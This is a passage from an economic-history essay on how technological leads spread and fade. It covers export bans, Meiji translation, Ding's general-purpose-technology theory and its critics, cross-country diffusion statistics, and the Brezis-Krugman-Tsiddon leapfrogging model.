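Losing control of the patents does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. One possible reason is that German firms worked harder once they had competitors. The 20% and 28% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different countries and sets of patents, and they do not show whether licensing narrowed Germany's lead in invention at all.

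Germany did lose much of its lead in production, and its share of world dye output had fallen to about half by the mid-1920s. The seized patents were only part of the reason. The war had cut off German exports from 1914, and several countries then protected the dye industries that had grown up in the meantime. As in French cotton, followers gained because the leader's goods were no longer available, as well as from access to its knowledge.

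### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan seems to have gained much more from written knowledge. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government set out to modernise the country, Japan went from exporting mainly raw materials to mainly manufactured goods in under fifteen years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024). The government had organised a huge effort to translate technical books, and translators first had to invent Japanese words for many machines and processes.

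*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2024) tests whether the translations mattered. If they helped, industries that could gain a great deal from the British inventions of the Industrial Revolution, such as textiles, should have pulled ahead of those that could gain little, but only once the books were available in Japanese.

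The study found that productivity in Japan began to grow faster in the industries that stood to gain most. An earlier version dates this change to the point when Japanese readers had as much technical literature as German readers had in 1870. Before then, productivity had grown no faster in these industries than in others. The 2025 version finds the same shift towards these industries in other countries and colonies with access to technical books in their own language, but not elsewhere.

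Japan also hired thousands of foreign experts, sent students abroad and set up model factories at the same time, and these measures probably helped the industries with the most to learn from Britain too. The timing and the comparison with other countries make translation a plausible cause, but they cannot fully separate its effect from that of the other measures.

Books helped Japanese cotton spinners more than patents helped American dye makers. By the 1870s engineers had been writing about cotton spinning for decades, and their manuals explained how to run the machines. The dye patents covered recent inventions and gave much less practical help. Japanese mills could also buy the kind of machinery Slater had to build from memory. The Osaka Spinning Company, which opened in 1883, used British machines, and British manufacturers sent fitters to install equipment for their Japanese customers.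 Fifty years later Japan overtook Britain as the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth.

### Cold War technology and encryption software

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Soviet computer makers fell so far behind that around 1970 their government told them to copy the IBM System/360, an American design from 1964. The first copies went into production in 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. The embargo made parts and manufacturing equipment harder to get, but Soviet factories also had little reason to innovate, so it is unclear how much of the lag CoCom caused.

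Export controls on manufacturing equipment worked only while every supplier obeyed them. The Soviet Union had lacked milling machines accurate enough to make quiet submarine propellers. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan illegally sold it such machines, with control systems from a Norwegian firm. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to detect, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

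Encryption software was far harder to control. American law classed strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only versions with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days. By then strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies left the country almost at once. Its supporters later printed the code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

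The government began relaxing the rules in 1996 and dropped most of them in January 2000. The controls barely slowed the spread of knowledge, but they affected adoption, because for years foreign customers received weaker versions of ordinary American products such as web browsers.

### What the leaders could withhold, and for how long

The table gives the time from the leader's first version to the follower's first working version. For the two spinning machines, the count starts at their British patents instead. The figure for iron is Bensimon's estimate of the gap.

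| Technology | Leader and follower | Delay | What the follower needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Britain, United States | Under 5 years | A carpenter who knew the design |
| Water frame | Britain, United States | 21 years | Someone who had run one |
| Coal-based ironmaking | Britain, France | About 35 years | A trained workforce |
| IBM System/360 | United States, Soviet Union | About 8 years | Parts and precise manufacturing |
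| PGP encryption | United States, other countries | Days | A copy of the program |

Bans did least to slow the spread of knowledge that people could copy completely, such as software or the design of a simple machine. They could do more to slow the spread of knowledge that a workforce had to learn on the job, which followers took two or three decades to acquire. Followers would probably have needed much of that time even without a ban, since Dufaud's French ironworkers worked beside British colleagues and still took years to learn. The bans themselves probably added years rather than decades, and they added less whenever a few experienced people, such as Slater or the Cockerills, left.

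## Steam, electricity and computers: comparing general-purpose technologies across countries

Dufaud's French ironworkers needed years beside British colleagues to match their skill, and Slater's mill in Rhode Island depended on what one man had learned in Derbyshire. Jeffrey Ding thinks ordinary skill of this kind also decides which country has the most productive economy. In his theory, a country takes the lead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, which requires large numbers of competent but unexceptional engineers. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the thesis behind his 2024 book, tests this idea against leading-sector theory in three periods. Britain took the lead in the first period and the United States in the second, while Japan failed to take it in the third.

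### Two theories of how a country takes the lead

According to leading-sector theory, a breakthrough creates a leading sector, which one country at first has almost to itself. Its firms can charge foreign customers high prices, and the profits pay for investment, influence and armed forces. Once the knowledge spreads, other countries make the same goods more cheaply, and the leader loses its advantage unless it also starts the next leading sector. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, wrote that great powers have come to dominate through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will put its money into frontier research and a few key industries, and will try to keep the knowledge from spreading abroad.

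Ding focuses on how countries use new technologies. Advanced countries can usually get each other's inventions by buying them, reading about them or hiring people who know them. But a factory gains little from a new machine until somebody has installed it, adapted it to the product and reorganised the work around it, and each industry has to solve these problems for itself. This takes decades, and the country with the most people able to do it gains the most. Ding calls the colleges, evening classes and engineering associations that train these people "skill infrastructure".

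| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, after wide adoption |
| What the leader does better | Inventing and exporting | Spreading the technology at home |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | In the many industries that use the technology |
| Institutions that help | Elite research, and barriers to leaks | Broad technical training, with close links to firms |

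Ding wants to explain a country's lead in productivity. He measures it by national income per person, industrial output per person and total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital).

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Britain's famous spinning machines date from the 1760s, but Britain became the most productive economy only decades later. In 1760, Dutch income per person was about 35% higher than British. Britain first moved ahead in 1808, and by 1840 its income per person was about 10% higher than the Netherlands' and 75% higher than France's. Britain's total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, and then by 0.75% a year until 1873.

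Ding argues that cotton's growth peaked too early to explain the acceleration of British industry. British cotton output was 23 times as large in 1815 as in 1770, but its growth was already slowing from the 1780s, whereas growth in industry as a whole rose from 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% around 1825. Between 1800 and 1860, cotton provided 43% of the increase in British exports but only 8% of the increase in national income.

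Iron fits the later date better. Growth in iron output accelerated from the 1780s and reached about 5.3% a year in the 1840s. Iron made up only 2% of manufactured exports in 1814–16, so export profits cannot have been its main contribution. Ding thinks it mattered because cheap iron made machinery practical in one industry after another. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were crude until about 1815 and improved greatly over the next twenty years. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18% in the 1780s to 34% in the 1830s.

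The steam engine plays only a small part in this account. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Manchester, a booming industrial city, had only about 32 steam engines in 1800. Efficient high-pressure engines were not economical for textile mills until the early 1840s. Steam added little to British productivity before the 1830s, and its largest effect came in the second half of the nineteenth century, when Britain was already well ahead.

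Economic historians disagree about how widely productivity grew across the British economy. Deirdre McCloskey credited 56% of the growth between 1780 and 1860 to agriculture and other sectors outside textiles, iron and transport, while Nicholas Crafts put their share at 27%. Ding points out that Crafts lowered the estimate for the whole economy but kept McCloskey's figures for the modern industries, which necessarily reduced the share left for other sectors. Crafts later accepted that those sectors might have improved more than he had allowed. Trade figures also support the view that growth was widespread. Peter Temin found that exports of other British manufactures, including glass, carriages and hardware, kept pace with cotton exports in the first half of the 19th century. If productivity in those industries had not grown while cotton improved, Britain should have begun importing their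 products.

Ding makes a good case that cotton alone did not put Britain ahead, but a weaker one that iron machinery did. Ironmaking accounts for no more than 3% of productivity growth in either estimate, so the gains must have come in the industries that used machines, and cotton spinning was one of the largest of those. The timing is also less decisive than it looks, because Britain overtook the Netherlands in 1808, when Napoleon's blockade was severely restricting Dutch trade. Some leading-sector theorists, including Modelski, also expect a second wave of growth from steam between 1815 and 1850, which fits a late British surge about as well as Ding's theory does.

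His evidence on skill is more distinctive. France was the world's centre of science at the time and had the best technical college, the École Polytechnique, but until the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into private business. England had only two universities until 1826, and of 498 British applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had not been to university. Yet two French travellers in 1786 admired the cast-iron machinery they saw everywhere in Britain, and called ironworking the trade "in which we are most deficient".

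Ding attributes the difference to places where working mechanics could learn. By 1850 Britain had around 700 mechanics' institutes, many of which held evening lectures, and by mid-century about 200,000 people belonged to a technical or scientific association. But most of these bodies opened in the 1820s or later, when industrial growth was already surging, so they may have been a result of mechanisation as much as a cause. Britain's apprenticeship system, which other researchers credit with supplying skilled mechanics in the 18th century, existed early enough to have been a cause.

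### The United States, 1870 to 1914

American manufacturers used machine tools differently. They lined up machines that each performed a single operation on a part, so the parts came out nearly identical and workers could assemble a product with little filing and fitting. Gunmakers developed much of this method in the first half of the 19th century, and toolmakers then carried it to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. British makers could match or beat the best American machine tools, but American tools were used in almost every branch of industry.

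In the 1870s, income per person was still about 15% higher in Britain than in the United States. The two were roughly level in the 1880s and 1890s, and the United States had a clear lead from about 1900. By 1913, American industrial output per person was about 10% above Britain's, and the United States produced 36% of the world's industrial goods.

Germany is harder for leading-sector theory to explain. It had most of the world's dye industry and outstanding university science, but its income per person was still only about 70% of Britain's just before the First World War. That was up from about 50% in 1870, a rapid catch-up of the kind poorer countries often achieve. Historians who regard the period as a contest over invention often treat Germany as the country that overtook Britain, and it did so in total industrial output, with 16% of the world total to Britain's 15%.

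The American and German training systems differed in the way Ding's theory requires. The United States had technical high schools, specialised engineering courses at universities and associations of toolmakers, which produced large numbers of mechanical engineers. Germany's strength was in research chemists. Ding argues that even in chemicals, American firms were better at spreading basic processes across many industries.

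Electricity came into wide use too late to explain America's rise, much as steam had come too late to explain Britain's. American factories did not adopt electric motors on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. Ding therefore credits metalworking machinery in both cases, and steam and electricity, two of the three most famous general-purpose technologies, played little part in either change of leadership.

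Stephen Broadberry, whose comparisons of national productivity Ding relies on, calculated in a 1998 article that American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones in 1870, and that this ratio changed little by 1913. The United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and by improving its services. Machine tools could explain why American factories were already ahead, but they explain less convincingly why the whole economy overtook Britain's thirty years later. Natural resources are another possible cause. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that American manufactured exports in this period relied unusually heavily on minerals and other raw materials, which the United States had in abundance.

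### Japan, 1960 to 2000

By the late 1980s Japan met nearly all the conditions for becoming a new leader under leading-sector theory. It had already taken most of the memory chip market. Between 1984 and 1990 American firms lost world market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics, and in 1990 Japan's share of world computer production passed America's. The political scientist William Thompson compared countries' growth in leading sectors that year and named Japan as the main challenger. The US Commerce Department expected American firms to trail Japanese ones in most of twelve emerging technologies before 2000. In 2024 the IMF published a review of Ding's book that likens the fears of that decade to the present rivalry with China over AI.

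Japan fell further behind the United States. Its income per person dropped from 81% of the American level in 1990 to 73% in 2007. Its total factor productivity was within 5% of America's in 1991 but 17% lower by 2009.

Ding's explanation is that Japan was good at making computers but slow to use them. Productivity in the industries that made electronic equipment rose about as fast in Japan as in the United States. The two countries differed in the industries that bought the equipment, above all services. In the early 1990s, services that relied heavily on information technology added just over 0.6 percentage points a year to Japan's labour productivity growth and just over 0.2 to America's. In the late 1990s, they added less than 0.2 in Japan and more than 1.2 in the United States. South Korea, which was behind Japan in inventing computer systems, overtook it in using them. Japan began to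 see similar gains after 2000, at least five years later than the United States.

Many studies blame a shortage of software engineers in Japan. Between 1979 and 1989, American universities more than tripled the number of computer science degrees they awarded each year. Japan's computing society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following changes that Americans had made six years earlier. In 1995 the United States had 68% more graduates and immigrants entering computing than Japan, and by 2001 it had almost three times as many.

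That last comparison overstates the American advantage, because the United States had more than twice as many people as Japan. Per head, Japan added more computing specialists than the United States in 1995, and the United States added about a third more than Japan in 2001. These figures fit a shortage of specialists that grew in the late 1990s better than one that had held Japan back from the beginning.

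The Japanese case counts against leading-sector theory because the predicted change of leader never happened. Ding accepts that the case does not strongly support his own theory, which is meant to explain why a change of leader happens. Defenders of leading-sector theory reply that by the 1990s the industries that mattered were software and microprocessors, which Microsoft and Intel dominated, so the country that controlled the leading sectors did come out ahead. Ding answers that the success of two companies does not by itself make banks and shops more productive. Microsoft and Intel often kept their technical plans to themselves, which made it harder for other industries to build on their products.

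### How electricity changed armed forces

Armies and navies had to learn to use electricity too, and the process took even longer than in factories. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, trace it from the mid-19th century to the Second World War. (Allan Dafoe works on long-term strategy at Google DeepMind.)

The military uses of electricity were much more varied and less dramatic than the electric weapons many people at first expected. In 1911 a magazine imagined a war in 1950 in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. In practice, searchlights guarded harbours against night attacks, electric circuits fired guns, and telephones and radio carried orders. *Dreadnought*-type battleships depended on electrical range-finding and communications to aim their heavy guns together at long range. Electricity also helped indirectly by making factories more productive.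 American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

The first practical dynamos, which turn motion into electric current, date from 1866. Even the armed forces that adopted fastest did not use the main electrical inventions widely until just before the First World War, almost fifty years later, and slower ones took until the 1930s or after 1945. Some of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to make full use of it, because senior officers saw that it would weaken their authority aboard their own ships.

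Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for people and equipment. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid an electrician sergeant about $40 a month, while civilian electricians of similar ability made about $100. The army switched its coastal forts from direct to alternating current because commercial power companies had done so and a separate system cost too much.

This dependence is the basis of Ding and Dafoe's main claim that a general-purpose technology tends to favour countries with strong civilian industries. Other scholars, including Horowitz, have suggested that technologies developed by private companies should spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, whose military worked hard at electrification, training scientists and subsidising firms. Its electric mines were so good that Japan sent a delegation to study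 them, and in 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But Russia had no large electrical companies of its own, and it did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity generation per person until 1930. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans read its unencrypted radio messages and captured about 100,000 men.

Russia was generally poorer and less well organised than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a narrow technology of the same period, in which Russia came much closer to the British standard. British submarines in the Baltic sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and Russia's best class sank eight there in 1916–17. So Russia could do well with a technology that needed only a small group of specialists, even though it did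 badly with electricity, which needed electricians everywhere.

The comparison is clever but small, and even submarines ran on electric motors under water. The German victory at Tannenberg also owed a good deal to two Russian generals failing to coordinate. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case, but suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, armed forces might still be learning to use it in the 2050s.

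### What the critics dispute

In an *Asia Policy* review roundtable on Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly agree that earlier writers paid too much attention to invention. They are less sure that Ding's theory is useful for prediction.

Drezner objects that nobody can say in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that some researchers can make a reasonable attempt. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts the different fields covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. This method might have identified electricity as general-purpose in the 1890s. But Ding does not credit electricity with America's rise, so a good forecast of general-purpose technologies would still not have shown which one would put a new country in the lead.

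Hindsight also affects the test of the theory. For Britain, Ding lists three candidate technologies (mechanisation, steam and the factory system) and counts the theory as successful if any of them fits the dates. He gives leading-sector theory the same latitude, with cotton, iron and the steam engine industry, so the comparison is fair. But a pass is weaker evidence for either theory when any of three candidates can produce it.

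Three cases are also very few, and in one of them the leader did not change. Ding's book adds a statistical comparison of many countries to examine whether those with better software training also use computers more. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen welcome this addition in the roundtable. The comparison covers one link in Ding's argument, but the claim that wide use then makes a country the leading economy still rests on the historical cases.

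David Kang, another contributor, thinks population explains the Japanese case more simply. He argues that a country with a third of America's people was never going to have a larger economy, whereas China, with four times as many people as America, needs only a quarter of its income per person to match it. Kang also blames a complacent Japanese political culture that put off reform. Ding corrects the population figure to about half of America's and replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He says Japan was a real challenger because in the early 1990s its income per person peaked at around 85% of America's and its total economy at 71%.

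Those two percentages cannot come from the same scale. A country with just under half of America's population and 85% of its income per person has an economy about 40% as large. The 71% figure for the size of Japan's economy reflects the exchange rates of 1995, when the yen was extremely strong. Ding cites a measure of power that multiplies the size of an economy by income per person. On that measure, Japan had about a third of America's power after adjusting for prices, but slightly more power than America at 1995 exchange rates. Kang's point about size is therefore stronger than Ding allows, at least for the claim that Japan might have become the dominant economy. It does not explain why Japan also fell back in productivity, which does not depend directly on population. The collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1990, and the banking troubles that followed, might explain that.

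Wei and Solingen ask how anyone could recognise good skill infrastructure before seeing whether the technology spread. Ding concedes that the form of this infrastructure has kept changing, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but says its function has always been to widen the pool of engineers. This leaves some risk of circularity, a problem critics also found in Horowitz's idea of organisational capacity. A better test would be to rate countries' training systems at the start of a period and then see which countries adopted the technology fastest.

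A deeper problem is that invention and use are hard to separate, because much invention happens while people are putting a technology to use. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ding cites, thinks Britain's real strength was in making small improvements to other people's ideas, and each of those improvements was also an invention. The countries that led in use were also prolific inventors. By one count, Britain produced 44% of the world's major innovations between 1811 and 1849, twice as many as the United States, which came second. Ding's evidence from France, Germany and Japan shows that a country can excel at invention and still not take the lead, but none of his cases shows a country taking the lead without being close to the frontier of invention.

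Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. If a technology takes decades to bring benefits, a government may do everything right and still lose to a rival whose schools improved a generation earlier. Ding agrees that this is awkward for governments and suggests one reason few act on the theory. Support for a leading sector benefits a small group of firms that will lobby for it, while better technical training spreads its benefits across the economy. He thinks scholars can at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

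### How long each kind of lead lasts

Britain lost its advantage in making steam engines at about the time it became the most productive economy. Watt's firm opened in 1775 and sold only 110 engines abroad in its first fifty years. By 1825 French and American manufacturers were selling similar engines for less, and in 1833 French firms had made about 80% of the engines in use in France. Britain kept its lead in productivity until about 1900, eighty or ninety years after it had overtaken the Netherlands.

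American experience in the late 20th century was similar. The United States lost its lead in memory chips after little more than ten years, and its lead in consumer electronics as well, but it remained the most productive large economy. Its gains from using computers came later, when Japanese firms were already making many of them. The United States led Japan in computer use by only five years or a little more, but this lead mattered a great deal because productivity in those years was growing quickly in the United States and hardly at all in Japan.

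A lead in inventing a technology therefore tends to start and end early, and can be outlasted for decades by a lead in using it, which starts later. A country that tries only to keep its inventions from rivals may be protecting the part of its advantage that would have ended first. This reasoning assumes, as Ding does, that every serious competitor can obtain the technology. France could buy or build steam engines, and Japan made its own computers. If a leader can withhold something that a follower cannot make or replace, the follower may fall behind in use as well.

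A lead in using one technology does not automatically carry over to the next. Britain had more good mechanics than any other country in 1840, but they did not keep it ahead once American factories reorganised around special-purpose machines and interchangeable parts. The mechanics may have slowed the change in Britain, since a firm with plenty of skilled fitters has less reason to buy machines that replace them. British shipyards later made much the same choice when they kept relying on their riveters.

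## What statistics on the spread of technologies show

Ding's argument that use matters more than invention rests mainly on three historical cases. Economists have looked for broader patterns in records of how many telephones, tractors or tonnes of steel each country used or produced each year. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention.

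The 45-year figure is weak evidence that technology leads last for decades, because it is counted from the invention rather than from the leader's first use, and most of the countries were never close to the lead.

### Working out when a technology arrived

Good records of when each country first used a technology are rare, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the way its use grew. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which puts the average lag at 47 years, explains the method. In simplified form, their equation is

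ln(use) = country's level + effect of income + *a* × year + *b* × ln(years since adoption)

Because of the last term, use of the technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The logarithm rises by 0.69 between the first and second years after adoption, but by only 0.02 between the 50th and 51st. If growth in use is slowing more sharply in one of two countries with similar incomes, the equation implies that this country adopted the technology more recently. The adoption lag is the time between the invention and the inferred adoption date.

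For steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn measure adoption lags from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. Their method dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Even the United States, a pioneer of the steamboat, has a lag of 25 years. The Japanese date is too late, because Japanese companies were running steamship lines in the 1870s. The method fits Japan badly because the country lost nearly all its merchant ships in the Second World War. It infers each date from a whole growth curve, so the date can be decades away from the arrival of the first machine.

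Comin and Hobijn could use only 836 of their 1,278 combinations of country and technology. For most of the others, their equation gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented.

Adoption lags varied widely, with a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39. They were also shorter for newer technologies, by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

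Part of this fall occurs because the data end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn date the internet from 1983, so no country's measured lag for it could exceed twenty years. Countries that had not adopted a technology by 2003 are not counted. But lags were already falling among much older technologies, which had a century or more to spread, so the cut-off cannot explain the whole trend.

Some follower countries became much faster at adopting technologies. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as quickly as rich countries did. These four were unusual, since Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the countries that use one technology most tend to use others most too.

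### Earlier arrival, lighter use

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimate both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income. They compare intensity with the average for 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan.

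| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity (Western = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The gap between how long new technologies take to reach Western and non-Western countries has narrowed. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, it took about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from about 42 years to between three and four.

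Intensity has diverged, with the trend line for non-Western countries falling from about 55% of the Western level to about 24% over the same period. The table shows that the decline was far from steady. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single drop around 1860, but a gradual decline fitted the data better.

Suppose an old technology adds 10 units of output per person in a rich country. A poor country gets it fifty years later and eventually uses it 80% as much, which adds 8 units. A new technology then adds 40 units in the rich country. The poor country gets this one after five years but uses it 25% as much, which adds 10. The rich country now produces 50 units per person with the two technologies, and the poor country produces 18. The poor country's output per person has risen, but it has fallen from 80% of the rich country's to 36%, even though the delay in getting new technology has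 shrunk from fifty years to five.

Comin and Mestieri think differences in when countries adopted technologies and how much they used them help explain why incomes diverged. Income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times as high as elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high in 2000. A growth model using their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use reproduced about three quarters of this increase. Long adoption lags accounted for half of the divergence in the 19th century, and lighter use accounted for the divergence in the 20th. These shares depend on the model's assumptions about how much a technology adds to output. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why poor countries used technologies less, though they mention bad roads, scarce credit and interest groups that resist change.

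Countries tend to catch up in the use of any one technology. Comin and colleagues found that differences in use narrowed by about 4% a year, a rate that would halve a gap in about 17 years. But a newer technology can open a wider gap before the old gap has closed.

### Estimates from 2026

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, updates these estimates and adds solar power, wind power, electric vehicles and three generations of mobile network. Across 31 technologies, the lag averages 41 years and ranges from 117 years for cotton spindles to two for 4G networks.

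Solar power took 56 years and electric vehicles 37, so not all recent technologies spread quickly. But these figures depend heavily on when the count begins. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the Bell Labs cell of 1954 and electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype of 1973, whereas they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009.

They put average intensity at 53% of the level in advanced economies, close to the 47% that Comin and Mestieri reported. Both figures include the advanced economies, which average 100% by definition. Without them, the figures are roughly 43% and 36%.

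Fink and colleagues also find that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented after 1990. But all three of those technologies are mobile networks, and the data record how many people live within reach of a signal, not how many use it. A village can have 4G coverage and hardly any smartphones. The result is therefore a weak reason to expect poor countries to catch up in the use of other technologies.

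Generative AI reached other countries even faster than mobile networks did. The United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. But people in a country can use an American chatbot heavily even if no one there can build one.

### Why a 45-year average is a poor guide to two rivals

The difference between using a technology and mastering it also affects the historical data. According to Wright's *Historical Foundations of American Technology* (2007), British companies supplied 87% of the world trade in cotton-spinning machines by 1913. They had begun making ring-spinning machines in the 1870s under licence from the American inventors, and sold improved versions worldwide, but most British mills kept their older machines, called mules. A count of ring spindles would therefore rank Britain low in a technology its engineers had mastered.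 Conversely, passenger aviation figures count every kilometre Chinese airlines fly, although China still imports the engines.

The averages also depend on which technologies are included. Comin and Mestieri took their 25 from a collection of 104, choosing those with records from many rich and poor countries. A technology that only one or two countries can produce, such as an EUV lithography machine, would not qualify, so the averages leave out some of the leads that governments care about most.

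Most of the countries are also far from the frontier. In Comin and Mestieri's data, 66% of the country-technology pairs come from countries in the poorest third of the world. Nuclear weapons show how misleading an average can be. Nine countries have them, and the eight that followed the United States took about 26 years on average (counting Israel's undeclared weapons from about 1967), but the Soviet Union took only four.

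Estimates of adoption lags are too rough to compare two advanced countries by subtracting one country's lag from the other's. To allow for error, Comin and Hobijn accept adoption dates up to ten years before the invention. Ten years is twice the longest lag in Bostrom's table of strategic races.

### How other rich countries caught up with the United States

Studies of a few advanced countries are more useful here. In *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership*, Nelson and Wright (1992) argue that the American lead after the Second World War had two parts with different origins.

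The older part of the American lead was in mass production, which relied on abundant natural resources and the world's largest domestic market. Mass production helped the United States overtake Britain around 1900, though Wright points out that the country did not yet lead in science. By the 1920s, American firms dominated world trade in motor vehicles.

The newer part was science-based industry. American companies opened laboratories and hired many scientists in the 1920s and 1930s. An analysis of 1.6 million patents, reported in *How Industrial Research Labs Turned the U.S. Into a Tech Superpower* (2026), also dates the change to the 1920s. After 1945 the federal government spent much more on university research and technical education. By 1950, with Europe weakened by two world wars, no other country came close to the United States in science-based industry.

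Nelson and Wright attribute the later narrowing of the American lead to changes that affected both parts of it. As trade barriers fell, a Japanese or German manufacturer could import its raw materials and sell worldwide, so American firms gained less of an advantage from their country's resources and market. Other rich countries also trained more engineers and spent more on research.

The United States may have helped Western Europe and Japan to catch up with it after the Second World War. *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that the countries that gained most on the United States after the war had also begun to adopt new technologies faster. This acceleration was associated with American economic aid and technical assistance. The association does not prove that the aid caused the acceleration, but the United States did want to strengthen Western Europe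 and Japan, which were its allies.

One economist's assessment of the US technology lead changed within a generation. Nelson (1967) wrote in *The Technology Gap* that something like a gap between the United States and Europe had existed for more than a hundred years. In *Policy Implications of Japan's Growing Technological Capabilities* (Nelson, 1992), he considered the convergence of the major industrial countries inevitable and irreversible.

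Nelson and Wright likewise concluded that the advanced nations had come to "share a common technology". Within a few years the internet boom had given the United States a new lead in productivity growth. Wright conceded in 2007 that the claim had failed as a forecast for the 1990s, but thought it might still prove right for the 21st century. Their explanation of how other countries caught up in existing industries may still be correct, but they could not use it to predict which country would lead in the next one.

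## Models of when a lead shrinks and when it grows

In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) argued that a leader's experience with one technology can make it slow to adopt the next, so the lead can pass to another country when a new technology arrives. They built a small model to show how.

### How experience can hold a leader back

The model has two countries, called Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Each can grow food or manufacture goods. They are equally good at growing food and never get better at it. The more a country has manufactured, the more productive its manufacturing workers become, although each further gain is smaller. A country's manufacturing experience helps all of its own firms and no foreign ones.

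Britain starts far ahead, so it makes all the manufactures while America grows food. Only Britain gains experience, and its advantage keeps widening. Americans benefit from cheaper British goods but have no way into the industry. Wages depend on what people buy. If they spend a share *m* of their income on manufactures, then

British wage ÷ American wage = *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

With a share of 60%, British workers earn 1.5 times as much as American ones.

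Suppose a new technology then appears. It will eventually be much better than the old one, but at first a worker using it produces only 80% as much as an experienced British worker using the old one. Switching would raise a British firm's costs by 25%, so no British firm switches. American wages are a third lower, so an American firm using the new technology has costs about 17% below a British firm's. American firms enter the industry, gain experience with the new technology and in time overtake Britain.

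In this model, British firms act rationally by not switching early to the new technology, because a firm that did would pay the whole cost of learning while its British competitors shared the benefit. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might do better by paying firms to switch.

Four conditions must hold for a challenger to overtake the leader with a new technology. Wages must be much higher in the leading country than in the challenger, and the new technology must look worse at first to experienced producers. Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new one must have much more room to improve. The 18th-century Netherlands is the economists' main example. It was rich from shipping, banking and trade, paid higher wages than England, and left cotton spinning to the English.

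The model calls its two countries Britain and America, but it fits America's overtaking of Britain less well. In the mid-19th century, skilled American shipbuilders earned more than British ones, which is the reverse of the model's first condition. The model also assumes that experience stays inside a country, but Irwin and Klenow found that memory-chip firms learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States as they wrote, but it did not. Their mechanism is more convincing where skills are local and hard to move, as in the British cotton mills that kept their spinning mules while British engineers sold ring-spinning machines to the rest of the world.

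The model does not predict how long a lead will last, because the leader keeps its place until the next breakthrough and nothing in the model determines when that comes.

### Catching up with a leader who stands still

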